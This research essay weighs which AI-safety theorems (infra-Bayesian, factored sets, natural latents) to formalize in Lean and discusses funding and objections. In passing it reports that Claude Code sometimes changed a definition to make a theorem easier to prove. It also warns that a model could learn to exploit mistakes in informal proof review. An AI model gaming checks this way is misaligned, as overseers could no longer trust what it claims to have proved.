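The regret bound for robust bandits should come first. AI models drafted its appendix proofs in 2026, and few people have read them. Its constants are explicit, so a mistake would be easy to recognize. The duality theorem should come next, because the rest of infra-Bayesianism relies on it and its original proof has gaps. Leike and Hutter's computability bounds for AIXI should come third, because under one definition of value they don't establish the conclusion that AIXI isn't limit computable.

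Self-trust comes last of these because it would take so long to formalize. Suppose the bandit proof has a 20% chance of containing a serious error and takes four weeks to formalize. That gives a 5% chance of finding an error per week of work. If self-trust took only 10 weeks, its proof would need a 50% chance of a serious error to match that rate. If it took 42 weeks, it would fall short of that rate even if the proof were certain to contain an error.

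The fundamental theorem of factored sets is a poor choice for this aim. It has two quite different proofs, so the theorem would probably still hold if one of them contained a mistake.

### If the aim is a shared library

Hutter's self-optimization theorem should be formalized first, although it is very unlikely to be wrong, because the infra-Bayesian learnability theorem can reuse most of its definitions of histories, policies, environments and values. The two proofs are also almost the same. One person could probably formalize both theorems in two to four weeks.

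The existence theorem for logical induction should come next, since its fixed-point lemma would be useful well beyond alignment. Factored sets follow, with Cartesian frames as a small addition. The duality theorem moves from second place to near the end. It would be very reusable, but Kosoy and Appel should first choose between payoffs and losses, or much of the library may need rewriting.

Some of this work may fit into existing libraries. *Updates* (2026) describes ArtificialTheorems, a Lean library of AI and machine learning theory, which includes a proof that stochastic gradient descent converges under suitable conditions. Reuse was also a motive for the Lean proof about debate. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise, but noted that the basic setting was now in place for any follow-up results.

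### If the aim is to give AI provers precise problems

An AI prover needs a formal statement, so most of the work here is writing and testing definitions. Theorems with known proofs are useful for testing a prover, but open questions are more valuable to formalize.

Finding the smallest constant for natural latents is the best problem available, because a Lean statement already exists and a prover can show progress by lowering the upper bound. That bound was 96, and a commenter on Lorell's announcement has since claimed one below 7, which is still too large to help with the coin-flip example. The open question about proof length in Löb's theorem will also be a good problem once somebody has chosen a proof system.

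Factored sets rank near the top for this aim because of Garrabrant's conjecture that the fundamental theorem still holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values each. Somebody has to decide which distributions count before giving the conjecture to a prover. If distributions on finitely many outcomes count, the conjecture follows from the finite theorem. The proof starts by fixing a value of Z and supposing that X and Y are independent given that value in every distribution.

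1. Restrict each factor to finitely many of its values. By the finite theorem, there are disjoint sets of factors J and K that meet the conditions for a history of X and of Y on this smaller set.
2. There are only finitely many possible pairs (J, K). If each pair failed on some finite restriction, they would all fail on a larger finite restriction containing those, which contradicts step 1. So one pair works on every finite restriction.
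3. The conditions for a history involve only two outcomes at a time, and any two outcomes belong to some finite restriction. So the same pair works on the whole set.

If the definition allows only distributions with smooth densities, this argument fails and the problem is harder. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing the definition, which is the usual objection to formalizing this field.

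### Resolution's case for theory

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is the best-funded organization making the case for alignment theory. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Irving, who helped invent debate, leads its research. Resolution argues that theory makes research easier to automate because proofs help distinguish real progress from apparent progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving called a proof "a purely verifiable reward" and said that AI models are better at tasks with such rewards.

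Resolution doesn't mention Lean in its launch post, its grant announcement or its agent foundations team's post. The launch post describes using AI models for "(informal) mathematics" and having a model check its work against one from another family. It also says a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments.

However, the argument about rewards is much stronger for formal proofs than for informal ones. Checking an informal proof depends on the reader's care, and Wentworth and Lorell believed their own false proof about resampling. A model trained to write convincing informal proofs could learn to exploit such mistakes. With a fixed formal statement, the model would have to produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

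Resolution has money for this kind of work. Its grant from Coefficient Giving is worth up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. A small part of the grant is for outside research and shared infrastructure. In Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician requests between $7,000 and $30,000 for two to six months of work. The larger sum is less than 0.02% of the full $160 million.

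The Manifund proposal is also a good model for how to do the work. For each result, the mathematician would write a short article containing only the definitions and statements, then a Lean version with test lemmas. AI systems would supply most of the proofs, and Comparator would check them against the Lean statements. The mathematician wants to write the statements without AI because Claude Code has sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Possible extensions include bounties for proofs and an experiment on how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations.

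### What the theories' authors want

Resolution's agent foundations team includes several people who could judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the original theorem. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They want to build on the tradition that produced logical induction, factored space models, tiling agents, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. But their current projects are about concepts, trust between agents, and the foundations of game theory, so formalizing the older theorems would take time from new work. Gillen writes that using AI to speed up research was one reason to join, but he isn't sure how much it will help.

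Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy don't seem to have published views on formalizing their own theorems, although such remarks would be easy to miss in a comment thread. Lorell is the clearest example of an author who chose to do it. In the Manifund proposal, finding out what researchers want comes after funding. It seems better to ask them first, since a few conversations would take little effort and might change the order of the whole list.

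### Are definitions the real bottleneck?

The strongest objection comes from people who otherwise favour this work. The Manifund applicant admits that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds back theoretical AI safety more than a lack of proofs does. For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. Resolution likewise suggests that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Alex Altair, who wrote in a LessWrong essay that agent foundations is not really mathematics, says the field is still working out which mathematical objects to study.

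Irving replies that automation would give people more time for definitions. If AI systems can quickly prove conjectures or find counterexamples, researchers can "play in definition space". This is plausible, since Claude Opus 5 refuted the stronger version of the natural latents theorem soon after a reader proposed it. But this approach works only if people can write each new definition in Lean quickly, which favours finite problems over infra-Bayesian logic.

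Proofs do sometimes hold up research. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell write that they were "bottlenecked pretty hard" and had spent most of four months on the problem. Their definitions were already precise enough for the eventual Lean proof. So the objection is a good reason to choose targets carefully, but it doesn't show that formalization is useless.

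Formalizing a theory early could also make bad definitions harder to change, because people are reluctant to discard work they have put effort into. AI provers reduce this risk by making proofs easier to replace. The risk is greater once other projects depend on a definition, so a library should keep unsettled theories in separate packages. If a project had formalized stochastic natural latents in 2024, the switch to deterministic ones in 2025 would have made some of its theorems less useful, but its definitions would still have been needed to state the theorem connecting the two.

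### Can an unreadable proof be useful?

An AI-written proof may convince readers that a theorem is true without helping them understand why, as Lorell's first proof did. But people can work on making such a proof readable after Lean has accepted it. Contributors to the natural latents theorem have since produced a blueprint, and the commenter who claimed a constant below 7 was working on a version that people could follow.

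Formalizing a proof can also help people improve it before they fully understand it. De Moura says the Liquid Tensor Experiment's team both verified and simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. The team started from a human proof, so this is weaker evidence about proofs that AI systems find by themselves.

*From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that mathematicians can build on formalized results wherever they were published. They can do so even if the proofs are unreadable. This benefit matters more for a result in a forum post than for one in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

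### Is agent foundations ready for formal proof?

Some critics doubt that the field's theories describe anything real. One commenter on Altair's essay argues that mathematics gives an unjustified impression of rigour until somebody shows that the model fits the world. The commenter thinks the theory of computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal definition, and that a theory of agency should at least have something to say about humans or current AI systems. Another reader replied that thought experiments and mathematics produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The commenter answered that theories like these succeeded because scientists later tested and refined them.

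The critic is right that Lean can't settle this, and a checked proof could make an irrelevant theory look more respectable. Miranda is much more optimistic about what mathematics can express, including love, but a formal definition of love could still be wrong. Even some people trying to organize the field are cautious. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 offers thoughts on what the field could be "if it turns out to be something".

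This doubt should count most against projects that take a lot of work and whose theorems nobody can test. It counts less against natural latents, since Wentworth and Lorell say that stochastic ones are fairly easy to look for in data, by searching for three variables that each mediate between the other two. An experiment could test whether the theorem's assumptions hold in a real dataset, which a Lean proof can't do.

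The other reason to keep projects short is that superintelligence may arrive soon. Gillen expects the team's research to be of little use if it does, and generally gives higher priority to slowing the race towards superintelligence. Irving thinks it may arrive in two or three years. If so, a two-week project could still affect what researchers do next, while a year spent formalizing self-trust would use up much of the time left.
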